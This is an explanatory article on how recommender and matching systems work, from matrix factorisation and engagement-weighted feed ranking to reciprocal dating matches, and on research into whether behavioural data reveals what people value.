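# Whether recommendation and matching algorithms can capture trust, relationships and experience

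## How recommendation and matching systems work

A recommender is software that picks a few items out of many for a particular person. Recommenders fill social media feeds, choose the next video on YouTube and arrange the films on a Netflix home screen. A matching system is a recommender whose items are people or organisations that must also accept the match, as on a dating app or a job site. Both learn from recorded behaviour, such as ratings, clicks, messages and viewing time.

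Few people dispute that recommendation and matching software can often predict what someone will click on next. People also care about whom they can rely on, their ties to others and what an experience will be like. They disagree about how much of this a log of clicks records, and the answer is not obvious. It depends largely on what the software computes, which is simpler than its reputation suggests.

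### Learning tastes from a table

Some recommendation systems use a description of a song to predict whether a person will enjoy it. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of the Music Genome Project, in which a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics for the internet radio service Pandora. Collaborative filtering instead uses only the past behavior of many users, assuming that people who agreed before will tend to agree again.

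A film recommendation system can work from a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a star rating wherever a user has given one. Its task is to predict the missing ratings, which make up almost all of the table. In the table Netflix released in 2006 for a public contest, about 500,000 customers had given some 100 million ratings to 17,000 films, leaving roughly 99 in 100 cells empty.

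Matrix factorisation, the method that Koren and colleagues describe, does this by giving every user and every film a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. Each place in the list stands for some trait. The film's number measures how much of the trait the film has, and the user's number measures how much that user likes the trait; either can be negative. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two lists. Multiply the first number in one list by the first in the other, the second by the second, and so on, then add up the results:

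predicted rating = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

Here the q's belong to the film and the p's to the user. Nobody tells the system what the traits are. It starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over all the ratings it has:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squared q's + sum of the squared p's)

The left-hand part is the squared error. The rest penalizes large numbers, with the constant λ setting the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the system could reproduce the few ratings in the table almost perfectly and still predict the missing ones badly.

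Much of any film rating depends on how harsh the person is and how widely liked the film is, rather than on the fit between them, so practical systems estimate those tendencies separately. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and a critical user called Joe tends to give 0.3 less. The starting guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9.

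A simple model of taste might use only two traits, which happen to resemble romance and spectacle. *Titanic* has 0.8 of the first and 0.5 of the second, while Joe's numbers are −1.0 and 0.4. The dot product is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which lowers the prediction to 3.3. If Joe then gives the film three stars, the prediction was 0.3 too high and the squared error is 0.09. The system adjusts all four numbers slightly to reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, the new prediction is about 3.24. The system repeats this for each rating, making many passes through the table.

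The traits that emerge are often recognisable. In the Netflix data, the strongest one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious drama with strong female leads. The next ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. The software had only each viewer's star ratings, with no information about plot, cast or genre. This is probably the strongest argument for the method, because it shows that patterns in behaviour can carry information nobody has written down, including some that an analyst would struggle to put into words.

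The predictions were only modestly accurate. Netflix's own system had a root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to big misses, of 0.95 stars on a five-star scale. The company offered $1 million to anyone who could cut that by 10 percent. By 2008 Koren and colleagues, working with another team, had cut it by 9.46 percent, or less than a tenth of a star, by blending more than 100 sets of predictions.

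Many services cannot rely on star ratings, so they use implicit feedback such as purchases, browsing, searches and even mouse movements. This feedback is plentiful, but it doesn't directly record opinions as ratings do, since someone may watch a film for reasons other than liking it. Koren and colleagues therefore attach a confidence to each observation, so that a show someone watches every week counts for more than one they had on once. New users pose a different problem, known as "cold start", because their row in the table is empty and the method has no data about them to use.

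### From millions of posts to one screen

A large social media platform has too many items to score each one carefully for every user, so it works in stages. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the common four-stage design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same stages.

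Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them for demotion later. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions or billions, to about 500 that might interest the user. On platforms where people mostly see accounts they follow, the candidates are largely new posts from those accounts. On other platforms, a smaller, cruder version of the main model selects the candidates, because running the full model on every item would take too much computation.

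Ranking gives each candidate a score and sorts by it. Re-ranking then adjusts the order so that the items work well together on the screen. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from the same author. Platforms sometimes add variety to keep users coming back rather than to broaden what they see. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that a monotonous feed may hold people's attention today but put them off over the longer term.

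Ranking matters most for this subject because it is the stage where a company has to put a number on the value of showing an item to a user. That number comes mostly from engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Models trained on past engagement estimate the probability that a user will like, comment on or share a post. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's summary of the method, which is to look at how similar users engaged with similar posts. The Netflix table used the same idea, but today's models are much larger.

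The ranking formula, which engineers call a value model, is the weighted sum of these predictions. In an illustrative version by Thorburn and colleagues, a predicted like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. With these weights, an angry clip that a user is likely to share can rank above a friend's news that the user is likely only to like.

| Post | Chance of a like (× 1) | Chance of a comment (× 3) | Chance of a share (× 10) | Score |
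| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend's news | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Angry clip | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The clip ranks above the friend's news even though the user is three times as likely to like the friend's news. Shares alone contribute 0.60 of the clip's score. With the other weights unchanged, the friend's news would rank first only if a share counted for less than a like.

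The full formula also adds 4 times the expected viewing time and subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news, and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. If the angry clip has a 5 percent chance of being clickbait, its score drops from 1.00 to 0.50, and the friend's news ranks first. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimises solely for engagement, which critics sometimes forget.

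Those weights are made up for illustration, but real ones are now public. In August 2026 the social network X released code for its main feed. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the release includes the parameters for weighing different signals, but not the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules. The architecture is much like the one Thorburn and colleagues described. X says a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, about −59 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

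If comments are treated as replies and shares as reposts, those numbers give the friend's news a score of 0.41 and the clip 0.61, so the clip still ranks first. But a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report the clip lowers its score by 0.234, which puts the friend's news on top. The formula gives dislike a lot of weight, but only if people express it by pressing a button.

X also keeps changing the weights. By December, a like had a weight of 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" had risen from 43.2 in August to 55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick. X has announced models to better predict how long someone will spend on a post and to identify posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* objects that an outrageous claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can.

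Sometimes staff set the weights by judgement and revise them when the product changes. If designers make the like button bigger, for example, more people press it and each like means less. Other companies let an algorithm tune the weights to serve a broader goal, and Thorburn and colleagues name Google and LinkedIn as examples. A typical goal is retention, or whether people keep coming back over weeks or months. Retention is harder to inflate with one irresistible clip, so it seems closer to satisfaction.

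Recommendation systems rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of something that matters but is hard to measure. The chance that a user will share a post is a proxy for the post's value to that user, and retention is a proxy for the value of the whole service. Proxies are unavoidable here because logs don't record value directly. People disagree about how much engagement differs from welfare, and about whether surveys or quality scores would be better proxies.

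### When both sides must say yes

A film recommender has to satisfy one person, while a dating or job site has to satisfy two. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a review of recommenders that serve several parties at once, notes that these sites define success by whether a match suits both people or parties, and credits a system called RECON as the first to use this mutual fit in online dating.

The system therefore needs two predictions for each pair and a way to combine them. Suppose Ana would say yes to Ben with probability 0.9, but Ben would say yes to Ana with probability only 0.1. Ana and Carl would each say yes to the other with probability 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.5 for both pairs, so it can't distinguish them. The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), works better because it stays low when either number is low. It gives Ana and Ben 0.18, and Ana and Carl 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities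 ranks the pairs in the same order. If the decisions are independent, the product is the chance that both say yes, which is 0.09 for Ana and Ben and 0.25 for Ana and Carl.

The predictions can come from a method much like collaborative filtering. In *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2015) treated two users as similar in interests if they sent messages to the same people, and as similar in attractiveness if they received messages from the same people. They used these similarities to compute a reciprocal score for each possible pair, and tested the method on data from a major Chinese dating site. As with the films, the method doesn't require anyone to specify what makes a person attractive or to whom.

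A matching system has to account for how many people each user can respond to. A million people can stream the same film tonight, but the most popular person on a dating site can answer only so many messages. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, therefore treat a place in other people's lists as a scarce good that the platform allocates. Places near the top are worth much more. In one common model, the chance that a user looks at the candidate in position k is 1/k, so the fourth candidate is a quarter as likely to be seen as the first.

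Tomita and Yokoyama found that maximising total matches left some users with far worse opportunities than others. Their alternative builds on Nash social welfare, an idea from economics, and multiplies users' expected benefits instead of adding them. If one user expects nine matches and another expects one, the sum is 10 and the product is 9. If they expect five and four, the sum is 9 but the product is 20, so multiplying favours the more even split. In experiments that included data from a Japanese dating platform, almost no user would have been better off with another user's exposure under this method, and the number of matches stayed competitive.

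The model takes as given an estimate of how likely one user is to choose another, and a match occurs when two users choose each other. It does not account for whether they go on to have a good relationship.

### What "capturing" a value could mean

People who argue about whether algorithms can capture what matters often mean different things by "capture". The easiest task is to predict choices correctly, such as whether a person will watch, reply or accept. It is harder to serve what the person cares about, because people do not always care about what they choose, and harder still to understand why they care.

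Brown gives a useful example of the difference between predicting what someone will watch and serving him well. Someone scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them, the video may have caught his eye although he thinks it a waste of time, or his spouse may have been talking to him. A recommender that has only the twelve seconds will offer more of the same in every case. In the second case, the prediction may well be correct, since the next video will catch his eye too, but watching it won't do him any good.

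A recommendation system can also serve people well without understanding why they like something. If 300 readers with similar histories loved a novel, the system can reasonably recommend it to the next such reader without knowing what they loved about it. The missing reason hardly matters when choosing a novel, but it does matter for bigger decisions, as Brown shows with an ordinary conversation. If his partner asks whether to take a new job, his answer "you should" is useful because he has known her for fourteen years. It is more useful if he adds that the job is managerial and that she has the makings of a great manager, because she can then weigh the reason for herself.

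A system that gives no reasons for its recommendations can also mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and pulls away from her family. But the system could be showing her those posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

Trust, relationships and experience are hard for recommendation and matching systems to capture. Trusting someone means relying on them when they could let you down. A relationship is a continuing tie between two people, so it is not a trait of either one that a profile could list. Experience here means what it is like for a particular person to live through something, and what they learn from it. Platforms hold proxies for these, such as a seller's star rating for trust, an exchange of messages for a relationship, and the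 minutes someone spent watching for experience.

There are three main views on how well records of behaviour can capture what people value. The first is that behaviour shows what people care about, perhaps more accurately than their own statements do, and that more data and better models are the way to fix the remaining errors. The second is that data can capture a person's values but engagement is the wrong data, so systems should measure something closer to what people want. People who hold the third view doubt that any measurement would be enough, because they think some values cannot be inferred from data at all.

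## The case that behaviour shows what people care about

Revealed preference is what an observer infers that a person wants from watching what they do. It appeals to people who build recommenders because how someone spends their time is better evidence of what they want than what they say. A person can say they love documentaries without giving anything up, but watching one takes an evening.

If actions are informative because they take time or effort, those that take more should be more informative, and platform staff report roughly that. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms. Participants found that long comments, bookmarks and time spent on an item predicted retention better than quick taps did. YouTube had acted on a similar idea in 2012, when it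 stopped maximising clicks alone and began counting viewing time as well. Clicks fell at first, but over the longer term more people kept coming back.

One person's record is always thin, but supporters answer that other people's choices can fill the gaps, and that a system can predict well without understanding why anyone likes anything. They can add that human advisers also work from limited information, so it seems unfair to demand more of software. As Brown points out, people pick restaurants by their star ratings, take jobs because a colleague calls the manager a "nice guy", and feel safer dating someone their friends have vetted.

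The argument is weak where it infers what people want from what they do. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that people's actions alone don't reveal their preferences. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting up, who may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed, and an observer can't tell which. What the evidence shows therefore depends a lot on what researchers measured. Asking people how good something was measures endorsement, at least roughly, while counting the minutes they spent on it measures only use.

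### Predicting what someone will find funny

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that recommender systems were better than strangers, friends or family at predicting which jokes a person would like. They chose humour because it is a subject where people should have an advantage over software.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments in a column for Valley News (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Everyone rated the same 12 jokes, then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The recommender also started from four ratings, but it had a model, built on the ratings of 454 people, of how liking some jokes relates to liking others.

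Another version used 33 jokes and 75 pairs, including spouses and close friends, and 71 percent of the participants had known each other for more than five years. The computer was right 61 percent of the time and the humans 57 percent, according to *It's No Joke*, which quotes a Forbes account of the work. The lead is small, and the computer was still wrong about two times in five, but it is impressive that it predicted better with the ratings of a few hundred strangers than people did after years of friendship.

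The outcome here is close to endorsement, since people said how funny they found each joke. But the recommender also learned from ratings, which are stated opinions. The study is good evidence that other people's ratings can fill the gaps in someone's record, but it provides little evidence about whether clicks would work as well.

Friends can also help with recommendations, and they seem most useful for choosing from a shortlist. *Recommendation as Generalization*, a paper from Princeton researchers, cites an earlier finding that complete strangers can recommend better than an algorithm when the user's tastes are unusual, which makes sense if the algorithm relies on finding similar people. In *Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing* (2014), participants chose films to share with a partner. When they chose from a list the algorithm had already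 tailored to the partner, the partner rated their picks higher than the algorithm's recommendations in general. When the list mixed recommendations for both people, the partner rated the shared films no higher than the algorithm's.

Yeomans and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to rely on the joke recommender, partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand. But *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This held even for forecasts of romantic attraction, where researchers had expected the opposite, though the effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In a study at Penn State, participants trusted collaborative filtering more than other kinds of recommender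 even when its picks weren't the best. People's trust or distrust of a recommender is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

The best-known result of this kind concerns personality rather than taste. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook Likes. The researchers trained a model to predict the questionnaire scores from the Likes, and asked the volunteers' friends and relatives to judge their personalities. The model's predictions correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, against 0.49 for the friends' judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Squaring those figures shows that the model accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in scores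 between people, and the friends' judgements for about 24 percent.

The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reports that the model needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

The comparison slightly favoured the model. Friends answered only 10 questions about the volunteer, and short questionnaires tend to be noisier than long ones. The model had also learned from thousands of completed questionnaires how people with particular Likes describe themselves, while the friends had no such training.

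Later reviews give lower figures for the software. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality via Facebook Data Mining* puts the average for Facebook data at 0.33 and concludes that this is too weak for judging individuals. *Digital data and personality* (2024), which poses the largest challenge to the 2015 result, pooled 42 studies of computer prediction and 30 samples of people judging other people. The computers averaged 0.30, while the humans did better, ranging from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, which reverses the 2015 ranking. The comparison is indirect, because the computers and the humans were mostly judging different people from different information. It therefore doesn't refute the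 2015 result, but suggests that the result depended on unusually good data.

There are also doubts about what the models pick up. According to *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), the few existing results suggest that predicted traits are less stable over time than self-reported ones, and text-based models do much worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on.

For the argument from behaviour, how the study measured accuracy matters more than the exact correlation. Youyou and colleagues scored the model by its agreement with what people said about themselves, so a perfect score would have meant matching the questionnaire. This can't show that behaviour is more truthful than self-description. A less famous part of the study, which predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, gives better support. The model's personality scores predicted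 some of these better than the volunteers' own scores did, although predicting that someone will use drugs doesn't show whether they want to.

### When people predict for themselves

The studies of jokes and personality compared algorithms with people who were judging somebody else. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared recommenders with people predicting their own ratings. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens, a non-commercial film site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 predictions, and in 551 cases they rated the film at least a day later.

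Chen and colleagues compared those guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. One recommender used matrix factorisation, the method behind the film table described earlier. Another predicted a member's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films. A combined model used all the machine predictions, along with facts about the film and the member.

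| Forecaster | Correlation with later rating | Average miss, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

People clearly won on the first two measures. On the third, where a coin flip would score 50 percent, they clearly beat MovieLens, but their lead over the trained models was small enough to be due to chance. Adding people's guesses to all the machine information cut the squared error by 26 percent. So people knew something about the film that the ratings hadn't recorded, perhaps that the trailer hadn't appealed to them.

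One worry is that people simply stick to a number they have already given. Chen and colleagues checked this using 238 cases in which a member had rated a film at least 30 days earlier, typically about four years earlier, and then reported not having seen it. The new guess couldn't have influenced the old rating, yet the two had a correlation of 0.67.

On these forgotten films, however, the recommenders did as well or better, at 0.69 to 0.73. The films were older and more popular, and the members who had rated them were the site's heaviest users, with a median of 1,941 past ratings. With that much data, a recommender may predict a person's taste about as well as the person can, but most people leave far less.

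The sample is small and consists of film enthusiasts, and only 2.1 percent of guesses led to a rating the researchers could use. Even so, the study weakens the claim that platforms know people's tastes better than people do. Behaviour still has a practical advantage, because platforms can record it without asking. MovieLens showed its question 3 million times and got no answer 98.8 percent of the time.

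### Taking the ranking away

Companies have a blunter argument for learning from behaviour, which is that people use a service less when it stops doing so. Cunningham and colleagues collected the experiments in which platforms gave some users a feed ordered mostly by time. In a 2018 test at Facebook, time spent fell by 3 percent after 10 days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020 experiments, time spent fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Staff from several platforms said that such losses persisted for months or years, so people don't seem to have just needed time to adjust.

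These experiments don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement. The ordinary feeds also used quality scores and many other adjustments, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent, which may itself have put some people off. The experiments also measured only the people reading the feed, not their friends or the people who write the posts.

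Even a clean result would show that people use something, not that they endorse it. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) that gave people phone time limits they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 16 percent, close to the 20 percent drop on Facebook. Because people chose this cut themselves, it was presumably an improvement for many of them. When a platform's experiment produces a similar cut, we can't tell from the minutes alone whether users lost something they valued or regained time they wanted for other things.

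Netflix might offer a better test, because its customers pay every month and can cancel. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study first posted in November 2025, modelled the viewing of two million US users choosing among about 7,000 titles. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor. They estimated how much viewing would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler:

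- by 4 percent with matrix factorisation, which Netflix was using about ten years earlier
- by 12 percent with a list of the most popular titles
- by 16 percent with random recommendations

These are simulations, but the team checked the model against an experiment that randomly varied how often people saw different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between categories had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

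The study also addresses whether people simply watch whatever the home screen shows them. People who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than the average user who isn't. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3 percent of that gap to those people already being more inclined to watch the title, and only 6.8 percent to the effect that showing it would have on anyone. The other 41.9 percent arises because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix picks than on the average user. Titles of middling popularity benefit most. This is strong evidence that viewing histories contain information about individual taste, and that the system does more than advertise titles.

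A strong response to a recommendation is weaker evidence that people are glad they watched. A viewer who can't resist a certain kind of show would also respond strongly to a recommendation for it, and the model would count that as good targeting. Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to customers but decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users. That caution seems right, since they measure viewing by whether someone watched a title for a set number of minutes.

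### Learning about oneself from a feed

Behaviour may also reveal things people haven't yet worked out about themselves. Brown's main example is the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown argues that people learn who they are partly from how others see them, and that a feed can add to this because it draws on things they never tell their friends.

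The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to an algorithm about what they think or feel give up responsibility for making up their own minds. His example is Amazon's Halo band, which inferred a wearer's mood from their tone of voice. There is something wrong with announcing that you are angry on the basis of a wristband's reading. Brown replies that House didn't defer to her feed in this way. The feed prompted a question, which she answered herself.

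The reply is convincing, but it means that the endorsement came from House's own reflection, while Netflix and Spotify had only patterns of use. One story also can't show how often a feed prompts a question that leads to no such endorsement.

The case does show a drawback of relying only on what people ask for. Brown notes that if House had completely controlled her recommendations, she would probably never have requested sapphic music, so she would have missed the prompt. Of the arguments for learning from behaviour, this is the hardest to address with a better questionnaire.

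A prompt can also mislead people, as Farah's feed misled her when she took it as a judgement on her behaviour. Brown argues that telling people "users like you" enjoyed similar posts wouldn't prevent this unless the explanation also made clear whether "like you" referred to what they had done or where they lived.

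## The case that engagement is a faulty stand-in for what people want

Critics of engagement often blame greed, since platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer. A more troubling criticism is that even staff who want only to make users happier, and who have a complete record of what users do, will go wrong if they read that record as a list of what users want.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. A more attentive host makes matters worse. The argument doesn't imply that engagement always misleads, since refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

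### Six reasons to watch for twelve seconds

The objection to using engagement rests on Sen's point, made in 1973 and 1977, that actions alone don't reveal preferences. Brown reports that Sen wanted observers to use other evidence too, including introspection and discussion.

Brown applies the point to the man who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. He lists six explanations, which call for different recommendations:

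| Why he stopped | What he would want next |
| --- | --- |
| He enjoys such videos | More like it |
| It caught his eye, and he has no preference between the two kinds | Either kind |
| It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos waste his time | More like the one he skipped |
| It caught his eye, and he thinks both kinds waste his time | Something else |
| His spouse was talking to him | The view gives no clue |
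| He watched it because he hated it | No more like it |

Recommenders learn from thousands of views, which reduces random errors in behavioural data but not systematic ones. A spouse's interruptions fall on good and bad videos alike, so their effect averages out. But when a man's eye is repeatedly drawn to videos he thinks are a waste of time, each view strengthens the recommender's wrong inference that he wants them.

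Brown uses an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to describe this man's trouble. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to keep scrolling. Frankfurt's example is an addict who hates his craving and gives in anyway. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because clicks and viewing time correlate poorly with them.

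### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the conflict into a small mathematical model. Each user has an impulsive side, which they call system 1, and a reflective side, system 2. They treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. The platform shows one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as the person still wants to be there.
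- **W** is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the person still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, so that the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. In the first, the person wants to be there. This part ends after each item with probability 1−q, so it lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Each item is worth v to the person and takes time worth W, so the net benefit of this part averages (v−W)/(1−q). Impulse makes no difference in this part, because the person would have carried on anyway.

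In the second part, the person has had enough but may not manage to leave. With probability p, the last item they wanted pulls them into one they don't want. That one pulls them into another with probability p, and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p/(1−p). Each has no value and still uses up time worth W. Putting the two parts together:

expected welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

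expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The person wants five items on average, and each is worth 1 more than the alternative. Now let the platform make its content more moreish and leave everything else alone:

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Welfare | Session length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

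Beyond 5/6, a visit would leave the person worse off than staying away. The model assumes people know roughly what their visits are like, so at this point the person quits and session length drops from ten to zero. The platform's staff would have seen engagement rise with every change and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues think this resembles heavy users suddenly announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

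They also prove that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with no benefit, which explains the zero in the last row. As long as some benefit remains, the platform can lengthen sessions a little more without driving the user away. A platform that sincerely wanted to help, and took long sessions as evidence of helping, would choose that level.

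The staff can't detect the problem from session length, because it counts both wanted and unwanted items. An average session of ten items could come from the content in the last row of the table, where welfare is 0, or from content with no pull on impulse (p = 0) that holds people's real interest for longer (q = 0.9), where welfare is 10.

Studying the whole spread of session lengths wouldn't help the platform either, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the probability of every session length the same. If v were 4, content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 would give the user a benefit of 14, while content with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 would give a benefit of 2. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser extension built to re-rank a feed for the user's benefit would face the same difficulty if it could learn only from engagement.

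### When longer sessions are good news

Engagement and welfare sometimes rise together. If the content doesn't appeal to impulse and the platform improves its quality, so that v and q both go up, people stay longer and benefit more.

Value and moreishness often go together, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, with W and q as before. Welfare then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, falls back to 5 at p = 0.8, and reaches zero just above p = 0.9. Session length rises the whole way, from 5 to about 14.5, so it doesn't show where welfare starts to fall.

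Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content in only two ways. It can be more moreish, meaning that it makes people keep watching on impulse, or it can hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen without any weakness of will. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Suppose items of the short kind are worth 3 each and have a 0.5 chance of keeping a viewer interested, while items of the long kind are worth 1.5 each and have a 0.8 chance. If neither kind is moreish and the time spent on each item would be worth 1 elsewhere, people watch an average of 2 items of the short kind for a net gain of 4, or 5 of the long kind for a net gain of 2.5.

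On the other hand, if nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best the platform can do for its users. The model alone therefore can't show how badly real feeds serve people.

It does suggest that platforms could look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. If the user in the moreishness table were busier, with time worth 1.5 elsewhere, they would gain 2.5 from a visit when p is 0 but lose 3.5 when p is 0.8, and would stop coming. So longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign.

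This is a point in favour of companies that tune their rankings for retention. But people in the model leave only when a visit becomes worse than not visiting, so high retention shows only that using a service is better than not using it. The user in the third row of the table keeps coming back even though the extra moreishness has removed four-fifths of the benefit they could have had.

The model's biggest assumption is that a person's reflective side is always right. Someone might enjoy an evening of silly videos and feel bad about it only because other people disapprove, and the model would give that enjoyment no value. The model also leaves out habit and assumes that people foresee how long they will stay. Someone who underestimated this would keep visiting even though the visits left them worse off.

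### Limits people set for themselves

Researchers can test how much real apps leave people wanting more by giving them a way to limit their own use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). All of them installed an app that recorded their screen time, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so in most cases people couldn't lift it when they were tempted.

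In one experiment, 78 percent of participants kept binding limits on their app use until the end. Participants' use of six tempting apps, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsers, fell by 22 minutes a day. They were also willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's behaviour simply shows what they want, because the limits only stop people from doing what they would otherwise do.

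The researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps today therefore seems to make people want to use them more later. Allcott and colleagues combined both results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, compounded by habit, account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the 22 minutes, which was measured directly, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

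The experiment also gives some evidence that people can predict their future use fairly accurately, since participants with neither limits nor payments underestimated it by only about 4 percent.

Some people seem to spend much more time on the same apps than they want to, and others little or no more. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same data, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent had said beforehand that they didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones.

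Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. The limits raised people's reported well-being by too little to distinguish from chance. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs roughly $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

Some features of the study could have affected the size of the effect. The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. Short videos have become much more common since 2020, however, which may well make the effect larger now.

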